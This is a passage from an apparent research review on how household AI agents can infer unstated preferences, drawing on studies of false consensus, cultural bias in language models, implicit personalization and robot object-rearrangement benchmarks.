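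They also tested whether a model could stand in for a whole population, which is closer to what an agent needs. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 70%, they treated it as a population in which 70% of people would say yes. The highest correlation between a simulated population's scores for the claims and the human scores was 0.43, and GPT-4o's was only 0.13. All 35 models combined accounted for 36% of the variation in the human scores.

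Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this comes from the later stages of training, which reward a model for settling on one preferred answer. An agent with this fault might treat an 80% majority for beef stock as near certainty and use beef stock without asking. Most of these models are now old, though, and a developer could ask a model directly for a percentage instead of reading it from the probability of a "yes".

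In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) asked text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, how many of 100 English speakers would think that an insurance policy covered a particular claim. It answered "ninety" 64% of the time and "eighty" 34% of the time, and its estimates accounted for 19% of the variation in people's actual answers. Showing it nine worked examples raised this to 33%.

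Even then, the model could be badly wrong. In one scenario, lightning cuts off the power, and a man with storm insurance drops a candle on his way to reset the circuit breaker, starting a fire that burns most of his roof. Only 3% of people thought the policy covered the fire, but the model most often estimated 90%. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) also tested language models on the same scenarios and describes their legal interpretation as unstable and out of step with human judgments.

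### People who think they are typical

Waldon and colleagues had collected the human answers to study false consensus, following an earlier experiment on contracts. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, asked people whether an insurance term applied to an unusual event. In one story, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and participants decided whether "pollution" was the cause. In the other, blasting for a new ski lodge damaged a neighbour's house, and participants decided whether "earth movement" was the cause. Participants then estimated how many of 100 people would agree with them.

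The lay participants were 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park. Half of them read a policy that covered pollution or earth movement, and half read one that excluded it. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, so a wish to help or punish the insurer doesn't explain them. Solan and colleagues also put the stories to 64 judges at a conference and asked them how many other judges would agree with them.

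| Group and story | Answer | Share who gave it | Average estimate of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The rest couldn't decide, and they too overestimated how many others would give the same answer. Laypeople were split almost evenly, yet each side expected a comfortable majority. The judges agreed with one another more, but those in the minority didn't know they were. On earth movement, the judges who said "no" estimated their support almost exactly, while those who said "yes" expected about as much support but had less than a third of that. Only seven judges said "yes" on earth movement and only four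 on pollution, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Most participants were also at least moderately confident in their answers. Someone who is confident that a word has its ordinary meaning has little reason to explain it.

The replication by Waldon and colleagues was much larger, with 1,380 participants and 138 scenarios covering 25 insurance terms. The scenarios came in 46 sets, each with three versions of the same situation. In one set, Tom's insurance covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and his roof is damaged on a windy day by:

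- the wind itself, which the researchers expected most people to think the policy covered;
- a toolbox he drops when his phone rings, which they expected most people to think it did not cover;
- waves that the wind drives into the house, which they expected to divide opinion.

For scenarios of the third kind, participants overestimated agreement with their answers by an average of 15.3 points. Solan's lay participants overestimated it by an average of 19.4 points for pollution and 23.5 for earth movement.

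Agreement and bias both varied greatly between scenarios. For some terms, such as identity theft, people answered all three versions in much the same way. Across the scenarios that the researchers had thought were clearly outside the policy, only 72% of participants answered "no". Waldon and colleagues concede that they probably showed some false consensus themselves when they wrote the scenarios. A developer who chooses an agent's defaults by intuition could also overestimate how many people share that intuition.

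Where people largely agreed, they tended if anything to underestimate the agreement slightly. Their estimates rose by only about two percentage points for every ten-point rise in actual agreement. Someone who shares a view with 20% of people may therefore expect almost as many people to agree with them as someone who shares a view with 80%.

Solan and colleagues also describe a 1977 study by Ross, Greene and House that included a question about bread. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52% of students did too. Those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% preferred brown, which left about 63% for white. On average, each group thought it was the majority, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

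The bias is hard to remove. Krueger and Clement, whose experiments Solan and colleagues summarise, found no significant improvement when they told participants about it. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that large rewards for accuracy don't seem to eliminate it either. Proto and Sgroi (*False Consensus in Economic Agents*, 2011) found it in an experiment with incentives, for people's choices as well as their characteristics.

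But people who hold a minority view often know that they do. In the Whiting and Watts ratings, 89% agreed that "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", and every rater, including those who disagreed, thought most others would agree. At least two of the three people who denied that running a country takes experience also knew that their view was unusual. Nguyen and colleagues used these claims as illustrations, so the claims may not be typical. How accurately people estimate agreement also seems to depend on the subject. According to CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, people overestimated others' agreement on religious claims and were almost exactly right about technical ones.

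### What silence reveals

An agent can learn something from an omission only if people with different defaults omit them at different rates. Let m be the share of people who hold the majority default, f how often they leave it out of their instructions, and g how often everyone else leaves out theirs. The chance that someone who says nothing holds the majority default is

m·f / (m·f + (1 − m)·g).

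Suppose that 80% of people hold the majority default and omit it from their instructions 90% of the time. The other 20% know that they are unusual, so they omit theirs only 20% of the time. Of 100 people, 72 in the majority and 4 in the minority say nothing, so the agent can be about 95% sure (72/76) that a silent principal holds the majority default. If false consensus leads the minority to omit theirs 90% of the time as well, 72 and 18 people say nothing. The figure is then 80% (72/90), the same as the majority's share of the population, so the agent learns nothing from the silence.

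In between, it depends on how many people in the minority know that they are unusual. If those who know omit their default 20% of the time and those who don't omit it 90% of the time, the results are:

| Share of the minority who know they are unusual | Chance that a silent principal holds the majority default |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 25% | 83% |
| 0% | 80% |

One argument for the population default is that people with unusual wishes will state them. This argument is only as strong as people's awareness that their wishes are unusual, and the insurance experiments suggest that this awareness can be weak. Suppose that people in an 80% majority expect 70% of others to agree with them. On the relationship that Waldon and colleagues found, people in the minority would expect about 59% of others to agree with them. If people omitted a default as often as they expected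 others to share it, an omission would raise the agent's confidence that the user holds the majority view only from 80% to 83%. That rate of omission is a guess.

In the tins example, whether the agent needs to ask can depend on whether households in the minority know that their choice of cupboard is unusual. With the figures used earlier, the agent should guess when it is more than 75% sure of the cupboard. Suppose 70% of households use the usual one. If the minority is fully aware, an instruction that doesn't mention the cupboard raises the probability of the usual one to 91%, and the agent can go ahead. Under complete false consensus, the probability stays at 70%, so the agent should ask.

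An agent should not assume that beef stock is acceptable just because a user hasn't mentioned avoiding meat. If 20% of people avoid meat, they would still make up about 5% of the users who say nothing about it, even if they were fully aware of being in the minority. The agent should ask unless that share is below 2%, which would require people who avoid meat to leave this out only about 7% of the time.

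People who avoid meat probably know that they are unusual where most people eat it, because menus and dinner invitations keep reminding them. Leaving the type of stock unspecified may therefore reveal the most about what someone wants, though it still doesn't justify a guess. Few people see enough of other households' cupboards to learn whether their own arrangement is odd, so leaving the place for the tins unspecified may reveal the least, but a guess there does little harm.

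A principal may also leave something out because they already told the agent last month. In that case the omission isn't evidence that they share the majority's habit, and the agent should check its records.

### From claims to kitchens

None of these experiments measured household defaults. Nearly a third of the claims that Whiting and Watts used came from campaign emails and books of aphorisms, and people may disagree more about those than about where to put eggs. Solan and colleagues chose insurance terms that had already divided courts, and Waldon and colleagues wrote a third of their scenarios to divide opinion. The amount of disagreement they found is therefore weak evidence of how much to expect in a kitchen. The raters and the participants in both insurance studies were also recruited in the United States, and the majority view may differ in other countries or between groups within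 one country.

Agreeing with a sentence is also different from having the habit it describes. Someone can agree that eggs belong in the refrigerator and keep their own in a basket, because they take the sentence to be about shop-bought eggs or because the refrigerator is full. Conversely, two people who disagree about how to word a rule may store their food the same way.

A study of instructions themselves could measure m, f and g directly:

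1. Recruit households from one stated population and ask each person to write instructions for a helper who has never been in their home, covering tasks such as putting away the shopping and making soup.
2. Record which features each person mentions. This has to come before any questions about eggs or stock, which would prompt people to mention them.
3. Find out what each person wants for every feature, and separately what the household does, by visiting or by asking for photographs.
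4. Ask how many of 100 households in the same population would want the same, and how much the person would mind if the helper got it wrong.

Researchers could then compare how often people with majority and minority defaults leave out each feature, and check whether the people with minority defaults who left it out were the ones who thought themselves typical. Giving some participants a helper who had already worked in the home for a month would show how much more people omit when they expect the helper to know. Estimating g to within ten percentage points takes about 100 people who hold a minority default, so if 20% of people differ on a feature, the study would need about 500 households.

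## Whether culture can stand in for the person

A group default is a compromise between the population default, which ignores most differences between principals, and the personal default, which takes time to learn. If an agent's only information is which country it is in, it can follow that country's habits on the first day and learn the household's habits later.

Suppose a company's agents work in 100 homes. Half are in a country where 90% of households refrigerate their eggs, and half are in one where 30% do. In total, 60 of the homes refrigerate them, so agents that follow the overall majority are right in 60 homes. Agents that follow each country's majority are right in 45 homes in the first country and 35 in the second, or 80 in total. Knowing the country therefore prevents half of the 40 mistakes that knowing each household could prevent.

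Knowing the country makes no difference to where an agent puts the eggs if most people in every country keep them in the same place. In the survey, 82% of respondents in India, 74% in Thailand and 89% in South Korea refrigerated their eggs, so an agent that went by these figures would use the refrigerator in all three countries. The country could still affect whether the agent asks. If misplaced eggs are as much trouble as misplaced tins, the agent should guess only when it is more than 75% sure, so it would ask in Thailand and go ahead in the other two.

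These calculations assume that the agent has accurate information about each country's habits and applies those of the right country. Language models often fail at both.

### The country that models assume

Mor-Lan and colleagues built LocQA to test how models answer questions that depend on an unstated country. They used 44 questions about matters such as emergency numbers, school holidays and the legal drinking age. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the answer for each of 49 locales (pairs of a country and a language), which made 2,156 items. The 32 models received only the question, so its language was their only clue to the country.

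Counting American answers would exaggerate the bias, because some are also correct elsewhere. A model that answers "21" to an Indonesian question about the drinking age may simply know Indonesian law. For each language, Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the rate at which local answers match the American one:

B_US = (1/|Q|) Σ_q [A_US(q) is in M(q)] − (1/(|Q||C|)) Σ_q Σ_c [A_US(q) = A(q, c)]

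Here Q is the set of questions, C is the set of countries where the language is spoken, M(q) is the model's response, A_US(q) is the American answer, and A(q, c) is the answer in country c. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. If a language is spoken in four countries and one of them shares the American answer to a question, the expected rate for that question is 0.25. A response that includes the American answer then scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and one that omits it scores −0.25.

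The average bias was 0.24, the difference between the observed rate of 50% and the expected rate of 26% given earlier. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

The measure penalizes thorough answers. In the four-country example, a response that correctly listed every country's answer would also score 0.75. The breakdown by type of response is therefore more informative than the total. The model replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5% of responses, added the American answer to the local one in 17.5%, and preferred an option shared with the United States over other valid ones in 8.7%. An example of a shared option is "911", which is the right emergency number for a Spanish speaker in Mexico but not in Spain.

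Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that American bias rose in every model family. They attribute the rise to the tuned models' tendency to offer several answers. The increase in a model's number of answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in its American bias. In a chat, an extra answer takes the reader a few seconds to read. But an agent putting away eggs has to choose one place, and LocQA doesn't show which of the listed answers it would act on.

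The preference for populous countries was clear in Spanish, where responses over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Responses in French favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A tenfold larger population added only 0.19 on a scale where 1 means that a country appears as often as its share of the answers would suggest.

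Mor-Lan and colleagues treat this as a bias because they compare the models with a standard that counts every country equally. If a model has to guess and can't find out more, the population default is correct. A Spanish speaker is more likely to be Mexican than Honduran, so the model should guess Mexico. But the errors always fall on the same people, and a household agent can usually find out more, for example from the shop's address and the currency on the receipt in the shopping bag.

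### Whether naming the country helps

People also carry assumptions from one country to another. Japanese speakers who are asked in English what colour a pumpkin is often say green, because most pumpkins in Japan are green, though they know that American ones are orange. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) describe the reverse in GPT-4o. Its answer was orange when the question was in Japanese, but green when the question was about pumpkins in Japan.

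To measure this, they gave seven models questions about names, cities and customs, each with one American and one local answer. In the implicit version, the question was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, and the language was the only clue to the country. In the explicit version, the question was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The models usually chose the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often in the explicit version. The difference was 22 points for the larger of two Gemma 2 models and 35 for the smaller, and it reached 68 for one small model in Bengali.

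The models' weaker command of Bengali or Turkish could explain some of that difference, since the explicit questions were in English. But the gap shrank sharply when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish, city or currency, in front of the implicit question. One word can't have improved a model's Turkish, so the models could evidently produce many of the local answers but hadn't done so.

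Text in a kitchen, such as a Turkish label on a tin or a receipt in lira, may be enough to make a model draw on Turkish habits, even if nobody meant it as a clue. A Turkish tin in a Berlin kitchen could have the same effect and might mislead the model.

Explicit signals also had drawbacks. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without naming the country in the prompt. Naming it made the versions slightly more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma 2 model but barely changed for GPT-4o. Another language model, acting as judge, also rated the stories that resulted from naming the country as more stereotyped. People from the countries concerned didn't rate them, so the evidence on stereotyping is weaker than the evidence on similarity. An agent that knows only that its principal lives in Turkey might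 likewise make lentil soup every time.

The researchers could reduce these drawbacks by adjusting the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They measured the average difference in activity between prompts that named a country and prompts that didn't, then added that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. The stories were more varied and less stereotyped than with an explicit prompt, but the method localised less well. On the two-option questions about Turkey, the smaller Gemma 2 model chose the local answer 56% of the time when language was the only cue, 70% with the adjustment and 91% when the prompt named the country. These models date from 2024, and later ones may need less help.

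More recent models still benefit from knowing the country. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested three models on 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries, such as whether a host in Indonesia should open a gift in front of the guest. The models wrote free advice, and two other models judged whether it matched the custom described in an online guide to each country. The percentages that matched were:

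| What the prompt included | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Qwen 3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| The country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| The country and its custom | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| The country and a false custom | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. The models' internal activity changed least when the prompt named the United States, which suggests that it was already their default.

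Naming the country still left a quarter to two-fifths of the advice at odds with local custom, but stating the custom itself removed most of those errors. A principal therefore helps the agent more by saying "we keep eggs in the fridge" than by saying "we're in Thailand".

The last row of the table shows that the models followed a false claim about a country even when they had answered correctly without it. Whether that is a fault in a household agent depends on who makes the claim. If a principal says that the eggs stay out, the agent should leave them out, even if every neighbour refrigerates theirs. But an agent that reads on a recipe site that Indian households keep eggs on the counter should weigh that against contrary survey evidence. Arif and colleagues found that training on examples of false customs raised matching advice to between 85% and 93%, though the models did slightly worse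 when the stated custom was true. An agent trained this way might resist a principal who accurately describes an unusual home, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### When the person departs from the custom

Matching a country's customs perfectly would still leave the agent wrong about anyone who doesn't follow them. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, examined this conflict with a test called PACT, short for Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off. Each item describes someone dealing with another person in a particular country, a local custom, and a personal preference that conflicts with it. For example, a dinner guest in India would like to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The model has to decide whether the guest should follow the custom or the preference. There are three versions:

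- The guest holds the preference and the host favours the custom.
- The host holds the preference and the guest favours the custom.
- Both hold the preference, and nobody present favours the custom.

The principal's own kitchen is most like the version in which both people hold the preference, because it has no host who could be offended by eggs kept on the counter.

The customs came from two existing collections, but GPT-4o wrote the preferences. Human checkers judged 96% of a sample plausible, though no one had reported having these preferences. PACT can therefore show how models treat conflicts between custom and preference, but not how often people have such conflicts.

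When custom and preference conflicted, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often, Qwen and DeepSeek mostly followed the custom, and Mistral almost always did. Most models allowed the preference more often when both people held it, but Mistral's rate hardly changed. The order of the model families is more reliable than the exact rates, since Llama's overall rate is 33% in one of the paper's analyses and 78% in another. The wording of the question also mattered. Mistral allowed the preference less than 1% of the time in the main test, but chose it in 43% of cases when Borah and colleagues asked what it would personally do. A developer who picks a model for a household agent may be choosing between custom and preference without knowing it.

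The models also made little distinction between important and minor preferences. Averaged across models, they allowed preferences about health, diet, safety or privacy 23.5% of the time and minor conveniences 24.4% of the time. The researchers sorted the preferences by keyword, so the categories are rough. But an agent that treated a dietary restriction like a wish to eat sooner would ignore the stakes, which are the main reason to handle the stock differently from the tins.

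The scene's location mattered more than age or gender. Models were more likely to allow the preference in Western and Latin American countries than in South Asia, East Asia or the Middle East. Llama allowed it most in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Some of this difference may come from the items, because customs about ritual or religion are harder to set aside than customs about tipping. But if the pattern holds for similar customs, a principal in Dhaka would have to insist more than one in Sydney to have the same preference allowed.

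Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 of the situations and what most people would consider appropriate. Participants agreed with one another least about situations set in their own countries, where an average of 80% to 81% chose the more popular answer, compared with 88% to 91% for situations set abroad. They also chose to follow the custom themselves less often in their own country (66% of the time) than in distant ones (79%).

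People may recognize a custom without wanting to follow it. In one Brazilian situation, 80% of Brazilian respondents thought a guest should accept coffee offered late in the day, but only 20% said they would accept it. An agent that applied the custom would have served most of them coffee they didn't want, even though it was right about what Brazilians consider polite.

The difference in agreement calls for some caution. Each question had only about 33 answers per situation, before any division by country. Small groups look more united than they are. If five people choose between two options at random, an average of 69% of them will still share the more popular answer. If the groups that judged their own country were larger than the others, some of the difference could be an artefact. The participants also had to imagine holding a preference that a model had written, which may have made them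 more or less willing to depart from the custom.

Borah and colleagues connect the result with earlier research in which people saw more variety within their own group than in others. Whiting and Watts similarly found that few claims had everyone's agreement within the United States. This affects who should choose a group default. A developer in London who asks colleagues what Indians do at dinner will probably hear a simpler rule than Indians would give. Asking people in India gives a less tidy answer, but to decide when to ask for clarification, an agent needs to know how much they disagree.

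The models were poor at predicting that disagreement. Borah and colleagues had each model answer the same items in the role of people from different countries and demographic groups, then checked whether its answers varied most on the items that had divided the participants. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. A model can therefore pick the majority's answer but fail to predict that the majority is narrow, and an agent built on it might not ask a question when it should.

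Giving a model a persona, by telling it to answer as someone of a particular country, age and gender, had mixed effects. The average gap between how often a model followed the custom and how often people did narrowed for the two models that had started furthest from people, from 28 to 22 points for OLMo and from 19 to 15 for Qwen. It widened for the two that had started closest, from 9 to 13 for DeepSeek and from 9 to 11 for Llama. On average, personas helped slightly for India and the United States and tended to do harm for the United Kingdom and South Africa. An agent therefore can't count on a persona such as "an older woman from Brazil" to improve its guess about the woman it works for. Age and gender made no significant difference to whether participants followed the custom, so those details may add little even for a model that uses them well.

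### The risk of stereotyping

Models can also assign people to a group that nobody has mentioned. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls this implicit personalization, in which a model infers a user's background from details of the prompt and adjusts its response to suit. It cites research in which models linked names to cultural attributes, with especially strong biases towards a few cultures, including Korean, Indian and Russian. It objects that such inferences reduce people to "feature vectors" and can worsen existing biases. For example, a household agent might see an Indian surname on a delivery label and leave meat out of the soup for someone who grew up in Leeds eating Sunday roasts.

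The objection has force even when the statistics are right. Suppose that 60% of a group avoid meat. With the losses used earlier, leaving out the stock gives group members an average loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Asking gives a loss of 1, so the agent should leave the stock out without asking. The 40% who eat meat then get dull soup because of what others in their group eat, while people in groups that mostly eat meat get to choose. If being judged by their group adds more than 0.5 to the meat eaters' loss, asking becomes better. If it adds 1, for example, the average loss from not asking is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Some people wouldn't mind, but others would mind much more than that, particularly if it happened everywhere they went.

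Forbidding the agent to infer anything doesn't solve the problem, because it still has to put the eggs somewhere. In LocQA and in Arif and colleagues' tests, when the country wasn't specified, models tended to behave as if they were in the United States or another English-speaking country. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) similarly found that speech models made little use of what a voice reveals about age and gender, and mostly reproduced the preferences of the text models they were built on. A rule against inference therefore replaces assumptions about a person's own group with assumptions about another group. This suits people who share the dominant habits, and they may not notice that the agent is assuming anything.

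The two sides disagree less if the agent chooses its evidence carefully. Where eggs should be stored depends partly on whether the producer washed them, so the country that sold them matters more than the country the principal's grandparents came from. The carton is therefore better evidence than the principal's surname, and using it isn't stereotyping. The agent has no equivalent evidence for the stock, because diet often follows religion or conviction, and a name is weak evidence of either.

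The agent can also use what it knows about groups to decide which questions to ask everyone. If it works in a city where some communities avoid pork and others avoid beef, it can ask every new principal what they don't eat. Nobody has to reveal their religion or correct a guess about it, and someone who eats both meats spends only a few seconds answering. The agent asks more questions this way than if it guessed by group, but the burden is small because it needs to ask each principal only once.

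Another approach is to use only what people choose to provide. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over time, told its models to use participants' questionnaire answers and earlier conversations but not to speculate further about them. The paper notes that inferences from personal data can stereotype and pigeonhole people, and leaves the effect on users' experience to future research. So it isn't yet clear how much people would resent an agent's guesses about their background, or whether they would welcome correct ones.

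An instruction not to speculate may not be enough, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matched conversations on the same topic that differ only in whether they contain clues to a user's background, such as foods, hobbies or cultural references, and never name the group. A developer could test for hidden responses to clues in the same way, by giving a shopping agent two bags that differ only in a jar of kimchi and checking whether it moves the eggs or changes the stock. The test would need more than one kind of clue, because an agent that passes with foods might still fail with names or dialect, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) suggests.

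It also matters how long the agent relies on a group default. The earlier formula also works with the group's share in place of the population's. With s = 1, a group share of 90% falls to 45% after one contrary observation, so a household that departs from its group's custom has to show the agent its own preference only once.

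## How well agents learn a household's habits

The updating formula handles recurring choices, such as which cupboard the tins go in. But the agent often has to put away something it has never put away in this house, such as a jar of capers. It then has no earlier examples to count, so it has to work out where the capers belong from where the household keeps other things. Since 2015, robotics researchers have moved from relying on large collections of other people's arrangements to relying on a few examples from the person concerned.

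### From other people's shelves to this one

Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, borrowed a method that film services use for recommendations. If two customers liked the same ten films, the service suggests to one of them an eleventh that the other enjoyed. Abdo and colleagues replaced films with pairs of objects. A person's rating of a pair is 1 if they want both objects in the same place and 0 if they want them apart. The method predicts a missing rating as

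r = μ + b_pair + b_user + v_pair · v_user

- μ is the average rating over all pairs and all people.
- b_pair is how much more readily people put this pair together than other pairs. It is high for salt and pepper, and low for candy and vinegar.
- b_user is this person's general tendency to put things together.
- v_pair and v_user are short lists of numbers that the method learns from the ratings. Multiplying them item by item and adding up the results captures a particular taste, such as grouping things by shape or by function.

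Before the robot knows anything about a user, b_user and v_user are zero, so it predicts the average opinion of each pair. It then gets some ratings by looking at the user's shelves or asking the user, and fits both terms to them. A penalty pulls the terms toward zero, much as the weight s in the updating formula pulls an estimate toward the majority's.

The predicted ratings can conflict. Someone may want pasta next to both rice and tomato sauce, but not rice next to tomato sauce. The last step therefore divides the objects among the shelves to match the ratings as closely as possible.

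In the first test, 15 people sorted 26 toys into up to six boxes. Four people used four boxes, seven used five and four used six. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.98 for predicting which pairs a person had put together, while predicting everyone's average rating scored 0.89. That gap matters more for a whole arrangement, because one misplaced toy makes the arrangement wrong. Given 300 of a person's 325 pair ratings, the method reproduced the exact contents of every box 80% of the time, compared with 56% to 58% for the average. With 100 ratings, the method did so 55% of the time.

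Predicting preferences in a new home would be harder than in this test. To enlarge their database, Abdo and colleagues made 50 incomplete copies of each participant's ratings, and the method seems to have had access to these copies when predicting the same participant's hidden ratings. The scores therefore show how well it predicts the preferences of people similar to those already in its data. Its predictions would probably be worse for someone whose preferences resemble nobody else's.

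Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, predicted exact positions instead of pairs. Their neural network, NeatNet, compresses a person's arrangement of a room into a short list of numbers (a latent vector) and learns to rebuild the arrangement from it. The vector is too short to record every position, so the network must capture habits that affect many objects. It works out a new user's vector from an example arrangement and places further objects as people with similar vectors placed them.

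Kapelyukh and Johns recruited 75 people through social media to arrange simulated scenes, which took each of them about five minutes. They trained the network on 67 and tested it on the other eight. On the dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters, although the network's input contained only objects and positions. The researchers then hid one object at a time and measured how far from its true place the network put it:

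| Object | Average error of NeatNet (cm) | Average error using the mean position of all training users (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| Cup | 5.72 | 11.42 |
| Knife | 1.44 | 13.48 |
| Fork | 1.18 | 15.06 |
| All four | 2.58 | 10.40 |

Knowing the user didn't help with the plate, which nearly everyone seems to have put in the same place. It helped most with the fork. But the mean position is a weak baseline for objects that different groups of people put in different places. If some people put the fork on the left and others on the right, the mean is in between, where nobody wants it, whereas a population default would put it on the more popular side.

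Kapelyukh and Johns also tested a method closer to a population default, which built a likely arrangement from the distances people typically left between objects. Test users rated its dining table and desk arrangements 7.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.0 for NeatNet's and 2.3 for the mean positions. Most of NeatNet's improvement over the mean positions therefore came from choosing an arrangement that people actually use, and a smaller part came from knowing the person. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because there were only eight test users.

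NeatNet's dining table arrangement scored slightly higher than the users' own (9.12 against 8.60). Kapelyukh and Johns think this is because people place things a little carelessly, and the network corrects for it. If so, an agent shouldn't copy an arrangement exactly, since a tin may be at the front of the wrong shelf only because someone was in a hurry.

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) works from the user's own examples instead of other people's arrangements. The user types a few placements, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these as the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then applies it to objects it has not seen, such as navy socks. The user supplies the rule through the examples, while other people contribute the model's general knowledge,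 such as the fact that navy is a dark colour.

Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios, each with two example objects and two new objects for every storage place. The model placed the following shares of the new objects correctly:

- 45.6% when it used common sense alone;
- 78.5% when it saw the examples and placed the new objects straight away;
- 91.2% when it first summarised the examples as a rule;
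- 97.5% when a person wrote the rule.

The scenarios had an average of three and a half places each, so random placement would have been right about 30% of the time, and common sense did little better. Wu and colleagues designed the scenarios to cover many ways of sorting, some of them unusual, so the low score for common sense is poor evidence of how much real homes differ.

Even with an early model, text-davinci-003, a real robot put 85% of objects in the right place across 240 attempts in eight test scenarios. The model chose a suitable place for every object the robot had located, given how the robot had classified it, so the failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects.

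A principal can also correct a written rule more easily than a latent vector. Someone who reads "dark clothes go in the closet" can reply that only the dark shirts go there.

### Learning from a half-full cupboard

TidyBot's users had to type their examples, but a robot can get examples from a partly stocked cupboard without any effort from the owner. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces a test of this called PARSEC. The robot is given a person's earlier arrangements of a space and its current contents, and has to add new objects the way that person would.

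Seventy-two online workers each arranged six sets of household objects in one of 15 simulated spaces, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The sets drew on 93 kinds of object. Ramachandruni and Chernova then removed objects at random to create about 110,000 test cases. All of these cases come from 432 arrangements, with about five people per space, so the test covers far fewer habits than it has cases.

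Many objects had more than one acceptable place. One person put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions, and seemed to care mainly that it was near the bread. People paid more attention to which things went together than to which shelf they were on when all the shelves were alike, but were more likely to assign things to a particular surface when there were several kinds.

An agent that only counts past placements can misread a household's habits. Suppose it finds the chickpeas in three different places over six weeks. The household may be forgetful, its members may disagree, or nobody may mind where the chickpeas go. The agent can look for evidence of which explanation is right, such as whether anyone moves the chickpeas back.

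Ramachandruni and Chernova propose ContextSortLM, a system built to handle flexible habits. It uses a language model to list all the places where a person has put each kind of object, then chooses between them based on what is currently on the shelves. It reproduced people's arrangements better than the other systems the researchers tested. In general, systems that used both past arrangements and the current shelves did better than those that used only one. When 108 online raters judged how well the results suited each person's preferences, ContextSortLM came first or second in every type of space. Neither measure quite shows whether the person would be satisfied, because comparison with a single target counts an acceptable alternative as a mistake, and the raters were judging someone else's shelves.

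Seeing where a household keeps its food makes the tins easier to place than they seemed on the agent's first day. Housekeep's annotators agreed little about where packaged food belongs, but an agent that finds a dozen tins on the second shelf can put new ones there without consulting anyone else's opinion. In an empty holiday flat, it would still need another source.

In PARSEC, Ramachandruni and Chernova also compared five real people with two invented users for one fridge. The invented users followed fixed rules, such as putting produce on the middle shelf. The real people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next, and their similarity to one another varied more. In the updating formula, s should be larger when households are inconsistent and smaller when they differ more from one another. Five people and one fridge are too few to show which effect is stronger, but the comparison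 suggests that tests with rule-following users make learning look easier than it is.

### Finding the preference and acting on it

When an agent puts something in the wrong place, it may have misunderstood what the person wants, or it may have understood and planned badly. Xu and colleagues designed the Preference-based Planning benchmark to tell these failures apart. It covers 290 preferences in a simulator of homes and other interiors: 75 about how to perform an action, such as how full to fill a cup, 135 about where things go or how to handle them, and 80 about the order of tasks. The main experiments used only the last two kinds.

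In each case, the model receives records of three episodes in which a simulated user did household tasks, and then an underspecified instruction in a new room. The records show several habits at once, and the model isn't told which one matters. In one case, the user's rule was to put fruit on the bed. In the episodes, oranges, apples and a strawberry went on the bed, while a DVD and a pen went on a table. Given a grape, a banana and a pencil, an older model, Llama 3, put all three on the bed. It had learned too broad a rule from the episodes.

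The researchers count errors as the number of actions they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. The correct plans averaged about 16 actions for placement and 36 for ordering. GPT-5.5, working from written logs of the user's actions, made the following average errors:

| How GPT-5.5 planned | Placement | Ordering | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the episodes | 6.07 | 21.92 | 14.00 |
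| After stating the preference it inferred | 2.41 | 12.48 | 7.45 |
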